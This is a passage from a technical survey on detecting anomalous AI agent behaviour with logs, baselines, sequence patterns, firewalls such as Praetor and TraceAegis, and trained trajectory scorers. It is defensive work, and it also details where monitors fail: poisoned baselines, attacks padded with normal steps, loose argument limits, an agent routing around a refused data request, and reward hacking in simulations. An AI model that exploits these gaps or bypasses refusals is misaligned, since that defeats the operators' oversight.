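With four memories per action, as in their experiments, this takes five continuations per repetition (one original and four altered), or 15 over three repetitions. That is too slow for a live service, so Pan and colleagues ran the pairs in advance and trained a smaller model to predict the four answers from what is known before the action. If any of the predictions for a memory is high enough, the detector flags that memory and has it rewritten. This added about 1.5 seconds per task, while rerunning the pairs live took roughly 20 times as long.

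On the hardest of three benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Luna running the agent, about 4% of the retrieved memories were drift-inducing. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the detector found 55% of these, compared with 40% for Claude Opus 5 with worked examples in its prompt. Out of 1,000 retrieved memories, the detector would flag about 23 correctly and 96 falsely. A false flag only causes the system to rewrite a harmless memory, which may be tolerable in small numbers, but task success collapsed when the threshold was so low that the system rewrote nearly all the memories.

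The method has other limits. A memory counts as drift-inducing if any of the four answers is yes, so even a harmless change of action is enough. Pan and colleagues change one memory at a time and acknowledge that this does not capture interactions between memories. If two memories contained the same false payment address, rewriting either one alone might change nothing, and the method would then miss both. Paired reruns also require an environment that the operator can restore, which is easy with a test database but impossible once a payment has gone out.

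### How a baseline goes wrong

The simplest fault in a baseline is too few runs. If a legitimate behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance that it never appears in a baseline of *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, this is 37% with 100 runs and 5% with 300. An open-ended agent may have many such behaviours. If it has 50, each independently occurring in 1% of runs, about one new run in six will contain a behaviour absent from a 100-run baseline, compared with about one in 40 for a 300-run baseline. A baseline of 300 runs from a single afternoon will miss more, because those runs resemble each other too closely.

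Bad behaviour in the training data is harder to notice. Suppose an operator has 1,000 baseline runs and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest anomaly score, expecting false alarms on about 1% of normal runs. If 20 of those runs contain the same attack and have the 20 highest scores, the threshold will fall in the middle of them, and about half of later attacks of that kind will go undetected. A baseline that lists every pair of calls seen is even more fragile, because one bad run is enough to make a bad pair count as normal.

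*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) argues that infrastructure metrics cannot show when an agent's behaviour has degraded, and that people find out only by reading logs one by one. Nobody can read every run, so before accepting the baseline, an operator can check all runs against the specification automatically, then read those with rare features and a random sample of the rest.

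The task mix can also change while the agent stays the same. If 90% of the research agent's tasks are lookups averaging 5 calls and 10% are surveys averaging 40, the overall average is 8.5 calls. If surveys grow to 30% of tasks, it rises to 15.5, with no change in how the agent does either task. A change in the mix can also hide a change in the agent. If lookups start averaging 7 calls while surveys fall to 4.5% of tasks, the overall average stays at about 8.5.

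The remedy is to keep an average for each task type and compute what the new mix should produce:

expected average = Σₖ wₖ μₖ

where wₖ is the current share of task type *k* and μₖ is its average in the baseline. With 30% surveys, the expected average is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 15.5, so a reading of 15.5 is no cause for alarm.

### Detecting a silent change of model

Many agents rely on a model that another company runs and may change without notice. The provider can alter the model's weights, numerical precision or serving software and keep its name, so a log that records only the name won't show the change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

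They detect such changes with prompts on which the model is nearly undecided about its first token. Suppose two tokens are in contention, the model's score for one exceeds its score for the other by δ, and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) is τ. The probability of the higher-scoring token is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ/τ))

When the scores are tied, p is 50% at any temperature. If a small update to the model moves the gap to 0.01, p rises only to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at 0.001. At the lower temperature, the model therefore goes from giving each answer half the time to almost always giving the same one. If one token had been far ahead from the start, the model would have given the same answer before and after the update, so the prompt would not have detected the change.

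Rounding and small variations between requests make exact ties common enough in practice, though in theory they should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues find them by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping any prompt that gets more than one answer. This search misses some ties, because an evenly split prompt gives the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases. They found at least one suitable prompt on up to 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model).

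Continuous monitoring used five prompts per endpoint where possible, with 50 reference answers to each prompt and three new answers every day. The measure of change is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of answer *i* in the reference and in the new sample. If the reference is split evenly between two answers and all three new answers agree, the distance is 0.5. On any one such prompt, this happens a quarter of the time even if the endpoint hasn't changed, so it helps to average over five.

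The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days. They counted a change as persistent if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least another four. They found 8 such changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms that one occurred because the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter model. Two others may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model.

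The remaining five have no outside confirmation, so some could be false alarms. On the other hand, the four-day rule excludes any change in the first or last few days of the study. The endpoints were also cheap on average, and providers may treat expensive models differently. Still, the confirmed case alone would have invalidated the baseline of any agent that used that endpoint.

Checking an endpoint hourly with this method costs an estimated $0.52 per year. The method works less well on models that hide their reasoning, because the operator can't see the first token. It would probably also miss a fault like the one at Anthropic. If 16% of requests went to a faulty copy that always gave one answer, an even split between two answers would become about 58 to 42, and three samples per prompt are too few to detect that. The test also reacts to very small changes in the model, so a detected change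 doesn't necessarily mean that the agent behaves differently. To find out, the operator has to rerun some known tasks.

### When to rebuild

A baseline needs rebuilding when somebody has changed the agent or its tools, and sometimes a smaller repair is enough.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The model, the agent's instructions or its software has changed | Rerun a saved set of tasks; if behaviour differs, build a new baseline from reviewed runs |
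| The agent has gained or lost a tool | Update the specification, then rebuild the features for the affected task types |
| The task mix has changed | Keep the baseline for each type and update the shares |
| The log format has changed | Recompute the features from the old raw logs |
| Alarms have increased and nobody knows why | Investigate first, and leave the baseline alone |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. Rebuilding the baseline from recent runs will nearly always stop the alarms, because whatever caused them becomes part of it. A baseline that updates automatically carries the same risk.

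Until the new baseline has enough runs, the operator can rely on the specification and on limits that don't depend on the model, such as which folders the agent may open. Running the saved tasks adds to the baseline, though 100 tasks run three times each cover less than 300 different tasks would.

The operator should also keep the old baseline, the specification it was built under, the saved tasks and the records of confirmed incidents. A new baseline is faulty if it would treat a past incident as normal. Comparing the new baseline with the first approved one, as well as with the previous one, can also reveal a change too gradual to show at any single rebuild.

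All of this requires the raw logs. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Agentverse, an agent-hosting platform that keeps only a rolling window of recent log entries, with no searchable history. An operator there would have to export the logs continuously to be able to recompute features or check old runs.

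## Checking action sequences against explicit patterns

An operator can use logs to compare the order of an agent's calls with explicit patterns, which people can read and correct. People usually write the patterns of bad behaviour, while a program can extract patterns of normal behaviour from past runs.

### Written patterns of bad behaviour

One common pattern is the repeated call. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, count step *t* of a run as a repeat if

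(aₜ, oₜ) = (aᵢ, oᵢ) for some earlier step *i*

where *a* is the call with its arguments, ignoring differences of formatting, and *o* is the result. If the triage agent fetches the orthopaedics checklist twice and gets the same text, the second fetch is a repeat. If the research agent requests a page again after a timeout and this time receives it, the result is new and the rule doesn't fire.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler version that ignores results and flags two calls with the same tool and arguments if they occur within *W* steps of each other. This version works with logs that omit results, but it would flag the sensible retry after the timeout. Both versions also count repeats when an agent is only waiting, for example when it checks every minute whether a job has finished and keeps getting the answer "still running". The documentation for PraisonAI, a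 framework for building agents, advises developers whose agents poll in this way to raise the threshold or switch off the relevant check.

OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, has separate thresholds for several patterns:

- The same call gets the same result at least four times.
- The same call ends in an error at least three times.
- The agent sends at least three messages in a row without input from the user or meaningful progress.
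- The agent alternates between two calls, with the same two results, for at least six cycles.

The last pattern covers oscillating retries. An agent might open one settings file, then another, then the first again, without making the same call twice in a row.

Runs with repeats are more likely to fail, but repetition alone is a poor reason to stop a run. Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without repeats for six models on tasks that need many tool calls, with the older history summarised to save space. On average, 59.5% of the runs with a repeat failed, compared with 33.4% of the others. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 48% and 12%, so cancelling every run with a repeat would have stopped slightly more successes than failures.

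A gentler response is to remind the agent to finish. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent that processes DNA-sequencing data and receives a prompt to summarise its work when it keeps repeating a call. The prompt fired 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop 12 times.

A change the operator made may also cause a sudden increase in repeats. When Chen and colleagues deleted the latest completed call from a small model's history, the model immediately repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the call was left in. An operator who has just shortened the agent's history should first check whether that caused the repeats.

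Agents can also loop while changing a word or two each time, which an exact comparison will miss. A limit on the total number of steps eventually ends these loops. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that has both loop detection and a step limit.

A refusal followed by another route to the same data is harder to put into a rule. Here is one attempt for the research agent. Raise an alarm at call *j* if there is an earlier call *i* such that

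1. result(*i*) = denied,
2. site(*j*) = site(*i*), and
3. nobody with authority approved another attempt between *i* and *j*.

In the run from the previous section, the statistics portal denied the agent access to a table, and the agent changed the address and tried again. The rule raises an alarm at that second attempt. It doesn't flag the next two calls, in which the agent searched for the same figures and opened a newspaper article, because neither went to the portal.

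Widening the second condition to cover every search and page request would catch both calls, but it would also flag an agent that accepted the refusal and moved on to a different part of the question. The rule should require that both calls are attempts to get the same data, but no field in the log records that. Even the narrow version can raise false alarms, since the agent might go back to the portal for a public page.

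### Short sequences of normal calls

The alternative is to extract patterns from normal runs. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) introduced the classic method in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They monitored system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. They found that complete sequences of calls vary too much to compare, but that the order of calls over short stretches was remarkably consistent.

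The method slides a window along a normal run and records in a database which calls follow each call at distance 1, 2 and so on, up to a distance *k*. It then scans each later run the same way and counts any combination missing from the database as a mismatch. A run of *L* calls has k(L − (k + 1)/2) combinations to check, which comes to 18 in the worked example, where *L* = 8 and *k* = 3. Changing one call in the middle of that run produced 4 mismatches, or 22%.

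They tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. The 112 test messages produced over 1.5 million system calls, but the database needed only about 1,500 entries, and new ones almost stopped appearing after the first 3,000 calls. With a window of six calls, successful break-ins through sendmail produced mismatch rates of only 0.3% to 4.2%, because most of an attacked run is still normal.

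The ranking of the results is less encouraging. A mail-forwarding loop between two accounts, which was an error and not an attack, had a mismatch rate of 1.8%, six times that of the least visible break-in. The mismatch rate measures how unfamiliar a run is, so a successful attack can score lower than a mistake.

Forrest and colleagues also kept adding normal messages to the database until the mismatches stopped, so the study gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary mail. In a follow-up, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) collected normal behaviour from live use as well as artificial tests.

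For the triage agent, let A1 be the keyword tool, A2 the recommending tool, B the orthopaedics server and M the psychiatry server. Suppose the baseline contains three runs: A1 → A2 → B, A1 → A2 → M and A1 → A2 → B → M. With *k* = 2, the database is as follows.

| Call | Next call | Call after that |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2 | B, M |
| A2 | B, M | M |
| B | M | |

In one new run, A1 → B → M, the agent skips the recommendation and picks the departments itself. One of the three combinations is new (B directly after A1), so the mismatch rate is 33%. In another new run, A1 → A2 → M → B, the agent does everything correctly but visits psychiatry first. Two of the five combinations are new, so this harmless run has a higher mismatch rate, 40%.

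More baseline runs would fix this example, because the agent would eventually visit psychiatry first. But an agent can keep producing new patterns unless the task limits them, whereas sendmail's fixed code limits the patterns it can produce.

The method also ignores the arguments of each action, so it would give the same score to an agent that emailed a report to a colleague and one that emailed it to a stranger.

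### Transition probabilities

The database treats a combination that occurred once the same as one that occurred a thousand times. Forrest and colleagues suggested instead using a Markov chain, which gives each possible next call a probability based on the current call.

Suppose that after any call the triage agent could do six things: call A1, A2, B or M, write a file, or finish. In 100 normal runs, it always went from A1 to A2. Dividing the counts would give A1 → A2 a probability of 1 and everything else a probability of 0, which is too confident after only 100 runs. Add-one smoothing avoids this by pretending that each of the six outcomes occurred one extra time:

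P(next | current) = (count + 1) / (total + 6)

The surprise of a transition is −ln P, so unlikely transitions have high values.

| Transition | Count | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 → A2 | 100 of 100 | 101/106 = 0.953 | 0.05 |
| A1 → B | 0 of 100 | 1/106 = 0.009 | 4.66 |
| A2 → B | 60 of 100 | 61/106 = 0.575 | 0.55 |
| A2 → M | 40 of 100 | 41/106 = 0.387 | 0.95 |

The last two rows assume that 60 of the patients went to orthopaedics first and 40 to psychiatry. Both transitions are normal, but they have higher surprise than A1 → A2 because the agent has a choice at that point.

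A detector has to combine these values into one anomaly score per run. Adding them penalises long runs, since ten ordinary steps with a surprise of 0.55 total more than a single A1 → B transition. Averaging them hides isolated faults. If a run has 19 transitions with a surprise of 0.05 and one of 4.66, the average is 0.28, which is lower than the surprise of one ordinary referral to orthopaedics. Taking the highest value solves both problems, although a longer run still has more chances to include a harmless but new transition.

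The amount of data also affects what the detector can flag. If the agent had visited psychiatry only twice, and had finished its run both times, any new step after psychiatry would have a probability of 1/8 and a surprise of 2.08. With the threshold at 3, the detector would flag A1 → B but could never flag a step after psychiatry. This is reasonable given how little data the baseline has on psychiatry, but an operator should know about the limitation.

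### A firewall built from normal runs

A chain that uses only the current call misses anomalies that depend on earlier ones. A longer memory helps, and so do limits on the arguments. Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, combined the two in a firewall called Praetor, which blocks unfamiliar calls before they run. It uses a finite automaton, a list of states with the permitted moves between them. A program builds the automaton from normal runs in four steps:

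1. **Define the states.** A state is a tool together with up to three tools called just before it. For a customer-service agent, sending an email after reading a ticket and writing a summary is a different state from sending one straight after reading the ticket.
2. **Record the moves.** For each pair of consecutive states, the program stores the arguments of the second call.
3. **Set limits on the arguments.** A number must fall within the range in the baseline, widened by 5% at each end, so refunds of $10 to $200 would give limits of $9.50 and $210. A category must be one that occurred before. Free text must be similar in meaning to earlier text. Arguments on a list of sensitive ones, such as file paths, must match an earlier value exactly.
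4. **Remove rare states.** The program deletes any state with fewer than three recorded onward moves. (An implementation has to exempt the last call of a run, which has no onward move to count.)

During a run, the firewall tracks the current state and looks up the agent's next call. If the call isn't listed for that state or an argument breaks its limit, the firewall blocks the call and logs it. The median delay was only 2.2 ms per call, because the slow analysis happens in advance.

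Dang measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved their malicious aim, on five agents from a public benchmark.

| Agents | Attack success with Praetor |
|---|---|
| Three structured workflows (customer service, operating-system automation, database administration) | 2.2% |
| Travel planner | 8.6% |
| Research agent | 12.6% |
| Average of all five | 5.6% |

On the structured workflows, 79.0% of attacks succeeded without any firewall and 12.8% against the comparison system, Aegis (unrelated to *TraceAegis*). Aegis tracks how often events occur but not the order of calls within a run. The fair comparison for the 12.8% is Praetor's 2.2%, because the 5.6% includes two harder agents for which Dang reports no Aegis result.

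Most of the improvement was against attacks that steal data in several steps. Aegis let 35% of these through, while Praetor stopped all 3,000. Both systems let through 2.0% of attacks that inject instructions directly.

Some of Praetor's success did not depend on checking sequences. In the customer-service test, 42% of the multi-step attempts used a tool that never appeared in the baseline, so a plain list of permitted tools would have stopped them. For the research agent, which had 64 tools instead of 15, the figure was only 8%.

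At first, the firewall rarely disrupted legitimate work. Of 100 normal runs held back from training, 2 failed because it blocked a call they needed. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.2% to 7.0%. Dang reports no such figure for the travel planner or the research agent. The failure rate rose to 24% when Dang replaced a fifth of the agent's tools. Adding 350 sequences that people had approved lowered it to 3.8% and was estimated to take an analyst almost nine hours.

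The length of the memory involves a similar trade-off. Dang wrote attacks that began with three normal steps before a malicious one. All of them succeeded when the memory held one earlier call, 45% succeeded when it held two, and none succeeded on the structured workflows when it held three. Extending the memory to five calls would have raised the failure rate on normal tasks from 2.0% to 7.1%, because each state then had fewer examples.

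Harmful values that resemble normal ones can still get through when the limits on an argument are loose, as they are for most free text.

### Splitting runs into units

Praetor treats every order of calls as a separate path, so a triage agent that visited departments in a new order might find itself blocked. The detector in *TraceAegis* avoids this by working out which tools are interchangeable. Liu and colleagues build and apply its profile in five steps:

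1. **Sort the tools into levels.** Each tool starts with the earliest position it has in any normal run. A1 is always first and A2 second. Orthopaedics and psychiatry each come third in some runs and fourth in others, so both start at level 3. The algorithm then lowers levels where necessary, until no normal run goes from a higher-numbered level back to a lower-numbered one.
2. **Split the runs into execution units.** A unit takes one tool from each level. A1 → A2 → B → M becomes A1 → A2 → B and A1 → A2 → M, and visiting psychiatry first gives the same two units.
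3. **Write generalised rules.** A language model reads each unit, with its arguments and results, and writes down the conditions under which the agent took the final action. One unit might give "knee pain → orthopaedics" and another "arm pain → orthopaedics". The model then merges these into "knee pain or arm pain → orthopaedics", leaving out conditions that don't fit most of the examples.
4. **Check the structure.** The detector splits a new run in the same way and flags it if any unit is unfamiliar.
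5. **Check the meaning.** If the structure passes, a language model compares each unit's conditions with the matching rule. The wording may differ, so "chest discomfort" matches "chest pain".

The fifth step is lenient because one matching item is enough for each condition, and the model ignores extra or missing ones. Suppose a patient reports ankle pain and psychological discomfort, and the agent visits orthopaedics but not psychiatry. The one unit in the run is familiar, and ankle pain is a good reason to visit orthopaedics, so the run would probably pass. Although splitting a run makes each step easier to check, a missing step becomes harder to notice.

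Liu and colleagues tried five language models, each with and without the profile. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, with profile | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
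| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

The profile improved F1 in all ten comparisons, but it sometimes also increased false alarms. With GPT-OSS-120B on the clinic runs, missed detections fell from 67 to 9 out of 300, while false alarms rose from 6 to 23 out of 300, judging by the published precision figures. An operator who had to investigate every alarm by hand might prefer to run the model without the profile, despite the lower F1. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and a stronger one might gain less from the profile.

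The structural check seems to depend little on the model. In the purchasing test, the detector caught all 150 runs with unfamiliar and malicious sequences, whichever of the five models it used. When the sequence was familiar but the contents were wrong, it caught 130 of 150 runs with DeepSeek-V3 and only 64 with Gemma, the smallest model.

Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the detector and repeated the clinic test with the two best models.

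| Version | F1, GPT-OSS-120B | F1, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 0.948 | 0.965 |
| Without the generalised rules | 0.892 | 0.908 |
| Without levels and units | 0.499 | 0.756 |

Splitting the runs was essential. Without it, the language model had to write rules for whole visits. One published example mixes gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology in a single rule, and one of that rule's conditions omits the oncology visit. Both models did worse with these muddled rules than with no profile of normal behaviour (0.865 and 0.850).

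In the company exercise, the detector caught 132 of 140 altered sequences. Some alterations put the steps in the wrong order. In others the order was normal, but a script had replaced the web address that one of the tools expected. The paper calls the detection rate "accuracy", but it is recall, because all 140 sequences were abnormal. Without a false-alarm figure, the result does not show how often the detector would have interrupted the company's ordinary work.

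### Which agents suit explicit patterns

Explicit patterns work best for an agent with few tools, a fixed workflow and some way for staff to approve changes. The clinic, purchasing and customer-service agents all fit this description. Their operators also get easily understood alarms, such as "contacted orthopaedics without a recommendation".

An open-ended agent has far more possible sequences. With Praetor's memory of three earlier calls, an agent with 15 tools has at most 15⁴ = 50,625 states, and one with 64 tools has almost 17 million. Dang's research agent had 1,120 states after 500 runs. Many legitimate sequences would be missing from such a small sample, and the firewall would block them.

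The method in *TraceAegis* has the opposite problem. Suppose a coding agent's normal run is read → edit → test → read → deploy. Because the agent reads again after testing, the algorithm has to put reading, editing and testing on the same level, and it splits the run into read → deploy, edit → deploy and test → deploy. If the agent later edits some code and deploys it without testing, every unit will be familiar and the run will pass the structural check.

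Tool names may also give little information about what an agent did. Many coding agents do most of their work through one tool that runs commands, so a log of tool names might show "run command" forty times whether the agent was fixing a bug or deleting a database. The arguments differ, but they are too varied to check against a list of accepted values.

Written rules can still cover the few actions that matter most. *Sapien* (2026) recommends a separate policy for each task, with rules that can depend on the agent's earlier actions and the information it has picked up, and it provides a language for writing such rules. For the coding agent, a rule might forbid deployment unless the tests have passed since the last edit. The agent could read, edit and test in any order, and the rule would still catch an untested release.

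## Scoring whole trajectories with trained models

An open-ended agent has too many legitimate sequences of actions to list. Developers can instead train a model on examples to score or classify each run. Such a model can handle a new order of calls or new wording, but its alarms are harder to explain than those triggered by a broken rule.

### Distance from a trusted policy

A version of this idea predates language-model agents. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In one simulation, the program controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Programs with small neural networks learned to merge, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that highway traffic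 never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck.

Because this change came suddenly as the networks grew, the results from smaller networks gave little warning of it. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed comparing each new policy with a trusted one, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily the best. The procedure has four steps:

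1. Run the unknown policy.
2. At regular intervals, take the situation it has reached and record the probability it gives to each possible action (*P*). Record the probabilities that the trusted policy would give in the same situation (*Q*).
3. Measure the distance between *P* and *Q*.
4. Combine the distances over the run, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

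One of their distances is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

In another simulation, a policymaker can raise, lower or keep the current restrictions during a pandemic. If the trusted policy gives these options probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%, and the unknown policy gives them 80%, 10% and 10%, the divergence is 0.31. The divergence ranges from 0, when the policies agree, to 0.69, when they have no action in common.

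The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. The Hellinger distance is another measure of the difference between *P* and *Q*.

| Simulation and fault in the reward | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
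| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and none was best on every task. The F1 scores overstate how well the detectors performed. On the first task, all three had a best F1 of 0.824, the same score as flagging all ten policies (a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1).

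In the pandemic simulation, the mean divergence did worse than guessing, while the range did well. The larger networks there raised restrictions earlier than the smaller ones. Perhaps the policies differed sharply on only a few days, so averaging over all the days made the difference hard to detect.

The method needs no examples of bad behaviour, but it measures only how far a policy is from the trusted one, so it can't distinguish a harmful policy from an improved one. For a language-model agent, an operator would also have to run a trusted model at every step and find a way to recognise when two differently worded searches are the same action.

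### Why averaging the steps fails

Detectors for language-model agents usually begin by converting each step's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A run of *n* steps gives *n* embeddings, and the easiest way to combine them into one for the whole run is to average them.

Averaging step embeddings dilutes anomalies. In a run of *n* steps, replacing one step's embedding *s* with an anomalous one *a* moves the average by only (*a* − *s*)/*n*. If the run has ten steps and the two embeddings are a distance of 1 apart, the average moves by 0.1, which won't stand out if the averages of ordinary runs already differ by 0.2. Averaging also discards the order of the steps, so a coding agent that deploys before testing gets the same average as one that tests first.

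Advani gave averaged embeddings to three standard detectors. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags runs that are quickly separated from the rest. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal runs. A variational autoencoder compresses each run and tries to rebuild it, which should work badly for unfamiliar runs.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
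| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Anomalies made up 46% of the test runs, so a run flagged by the isolation forest was slightly less likely to be anomalous than a run picked at random.

Advani blames the averaging, which is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate its effect. None of the three baselines scored the steps separately and kept the highest score, which would have avoided the dilution without a new kind of model. Advani instead trained the embedding model to place each task close to its own trajectory. This raised F1 to about 0.82, but the result was brittle to changes in trajectory format.

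### Scoring the sequence and the task together

Trajectory Guard, Advani's final model, reads the steps in order and compares the run with the task. It works as follows:

1. A small off-the-shelf model converts the task and each step into embeddings of 384 numbers.
2. One network compresses the task's embedding into 128 numbers, called *v*ₜ.
3. A recurrent network reads the steps one at a time, updating a summary of 128 numbers after each. The final summary is *v*ₛ.
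4. Another recurrent network tries to rebuild the whole sequence of step embeddings from *v*ₛ.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

The contrastive loss concerns whether the plan suits the task. It compares the distance from the task to its own run with the distance from the task to a run for some other task:

L_contrastive = max(0, d(own) − d(other) + 1)

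If the distances are 0.4 and 1.1, the loss is 0.3, and training pushes the other run further away. If they are 0.4 and 1.8, the loss is 0 because the other run is already far enough away. The reconstruction loss is the mean squared error of the rebuilt sequence. The network learns to rebuild sequences like those in its training data, so this loss relates to whether the steps form a coherent plan.

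In one test pair, an agent looks up new music releases and then a rock chart. The corrupted version also closes the music app between the two lookups and opens a podcast app at the end. The contrastive part should help detect the podcast step, because podcasts don't suit the task, while closing the music app midway is more a problem with the order of actions.

Advani trained the model on 5,752 good trajectories and no bad ones, but used some corrupted runs to set the threshold. F1 on the validation runs was 0.82 with only the contrastive loss, 0.75 with only the reconstruction loss, and 0.92 with both. The two losses evidently catch somewhat different anomalies.

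On the main test, F1 was again 0.92. The table compares the model with four LLM judges. The counts are approximate because they come from rounded precision and recall figures.

| Detector | Missed, of 836 anomalies | False alarms, of 1,000 good runs | F1 | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 75 | 49 | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 17 | 62 | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini | 25 | 100 | 0.92 | 735 ms |
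| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 50 | 235 | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini | 150 | 171 | 0.81 | 892 ms |

The best judge was more accurate than Trajectory Guard, missing less than a quarter as many anomalies while raising 13 more false alarms. It was also an inexpensive model that is now several generations old. The reasons to use Trajectory Guard are therefore its speed and cost. Speed matters if a detector has to check every call of a fast agent, but another 0.6 seconds would hardly be noticeable for something like the research agent in the earlier example, whose calls were at least three seconds apart.

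The model is also weaker on long runs. F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of 2 to 5 steps to 0.87 for runs of 11 or more, mainly because of lower precision. The summary has 128 numbers however long the run is. A three-step run has 1,152 numbers to compress and an eleven-step run has 4,224, so the network rebuilds long runs less accurately and may flag them even when nothing is wrong. Many agents take hundreds of steps. Advani suggests using attention, which gives a network direct access to every step instead of a single summary. *DriftNet* (2026) uses a transformer (a network built on attention) to detect and locate prompt injections.

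Advani also tested the model on two outside collections. Its recall was 0.86 on 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 0.92 on 184 failures of multi-agent systems. These results are hard to interpret because neither collection included normal runs, and a detector that flagged everything would have had a recall of 1. The model may have flagged some runs because their format was unfamiliar. Testing it on a few hundred normal runs in the same format would have shown whether this happened.

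### A small model that names the faulty step

Trajectory Guard scores the whole run, but an operator who wants to undo a mistake also has to know where it happened. In *TrajAD*, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to read a trajectory and write a short report with a verdict and the number of the first faulty step.

They used low-rank adaptation, a cheap way of training a large model. It leaves each of the model's weight matrices W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

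h = (W₀ + BA)x

and only *A* and *B* change. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns and the thin matrices have a width of 8, training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The training makes the correct report less surprising to the model, in the same sense of surprise (−ln P) as for the transition probabilities above.

While the agent runs, the detector reads its history so far at fixed intervals. After an alarm, the agent returns to its state before the faulty step. With a check every five steps, an agent could take up to four more steps before the detector catches the fault, which is too late if one of those steps sends a payment.

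The models used for comparison were small and had no special training for the task. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for detecting anomalies and the F1 score for detecting normal runs. Half of this dataset is anomalous, so flagging every run would give a macro-F1 of only 33%.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Exact localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |
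| Gemma-3-4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |

Training improved detection by 11 percentage points and localisation by much more, though the localisation measure may exaggerate the gain. An answer counts only if it gives the right step number and its description of the error resembles the reference text, compared character by character. The description is required because, in preliminary tests, models scored about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often without identifying the actual fault. But a trained model has also learned how the reference descriptions are worded, so an untrained model might find the same fault, describe it in other words and get no credit. The similarity threshold is low, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

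To test whether the skill transfers, Liu and colleagues trained on four of the five domains and left out embodied AI (agents acting in simulated physical settings).

| Tested on embodied AI | Macro-F1 | Exact localisation |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 70.9% | 11.5% |
| Trained on the other four domains | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| Trained on all five | 83.8% | 52.5% |

Detection transferred almost completely, but localisation only partly. This is encouraging for an operator whose agent does work absent from the detector's training data. However, the same procedure produced the faults in all five domains, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the writing of the language model that completed the faulty runs. Real failures would not contain that writing.

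More data and a larger model did not always help. Training on 50,000 runs gave a macro-F1 of 85.3%, better than training on all 60,000, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the full set reached only 79.0%. Liu and colleagues conclude that scaling up does not solve localisation, but their evidence covers only an increase from 4 to 8 billion parameters, and they tested none of the strongest models available at the time.

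### Large models as judges

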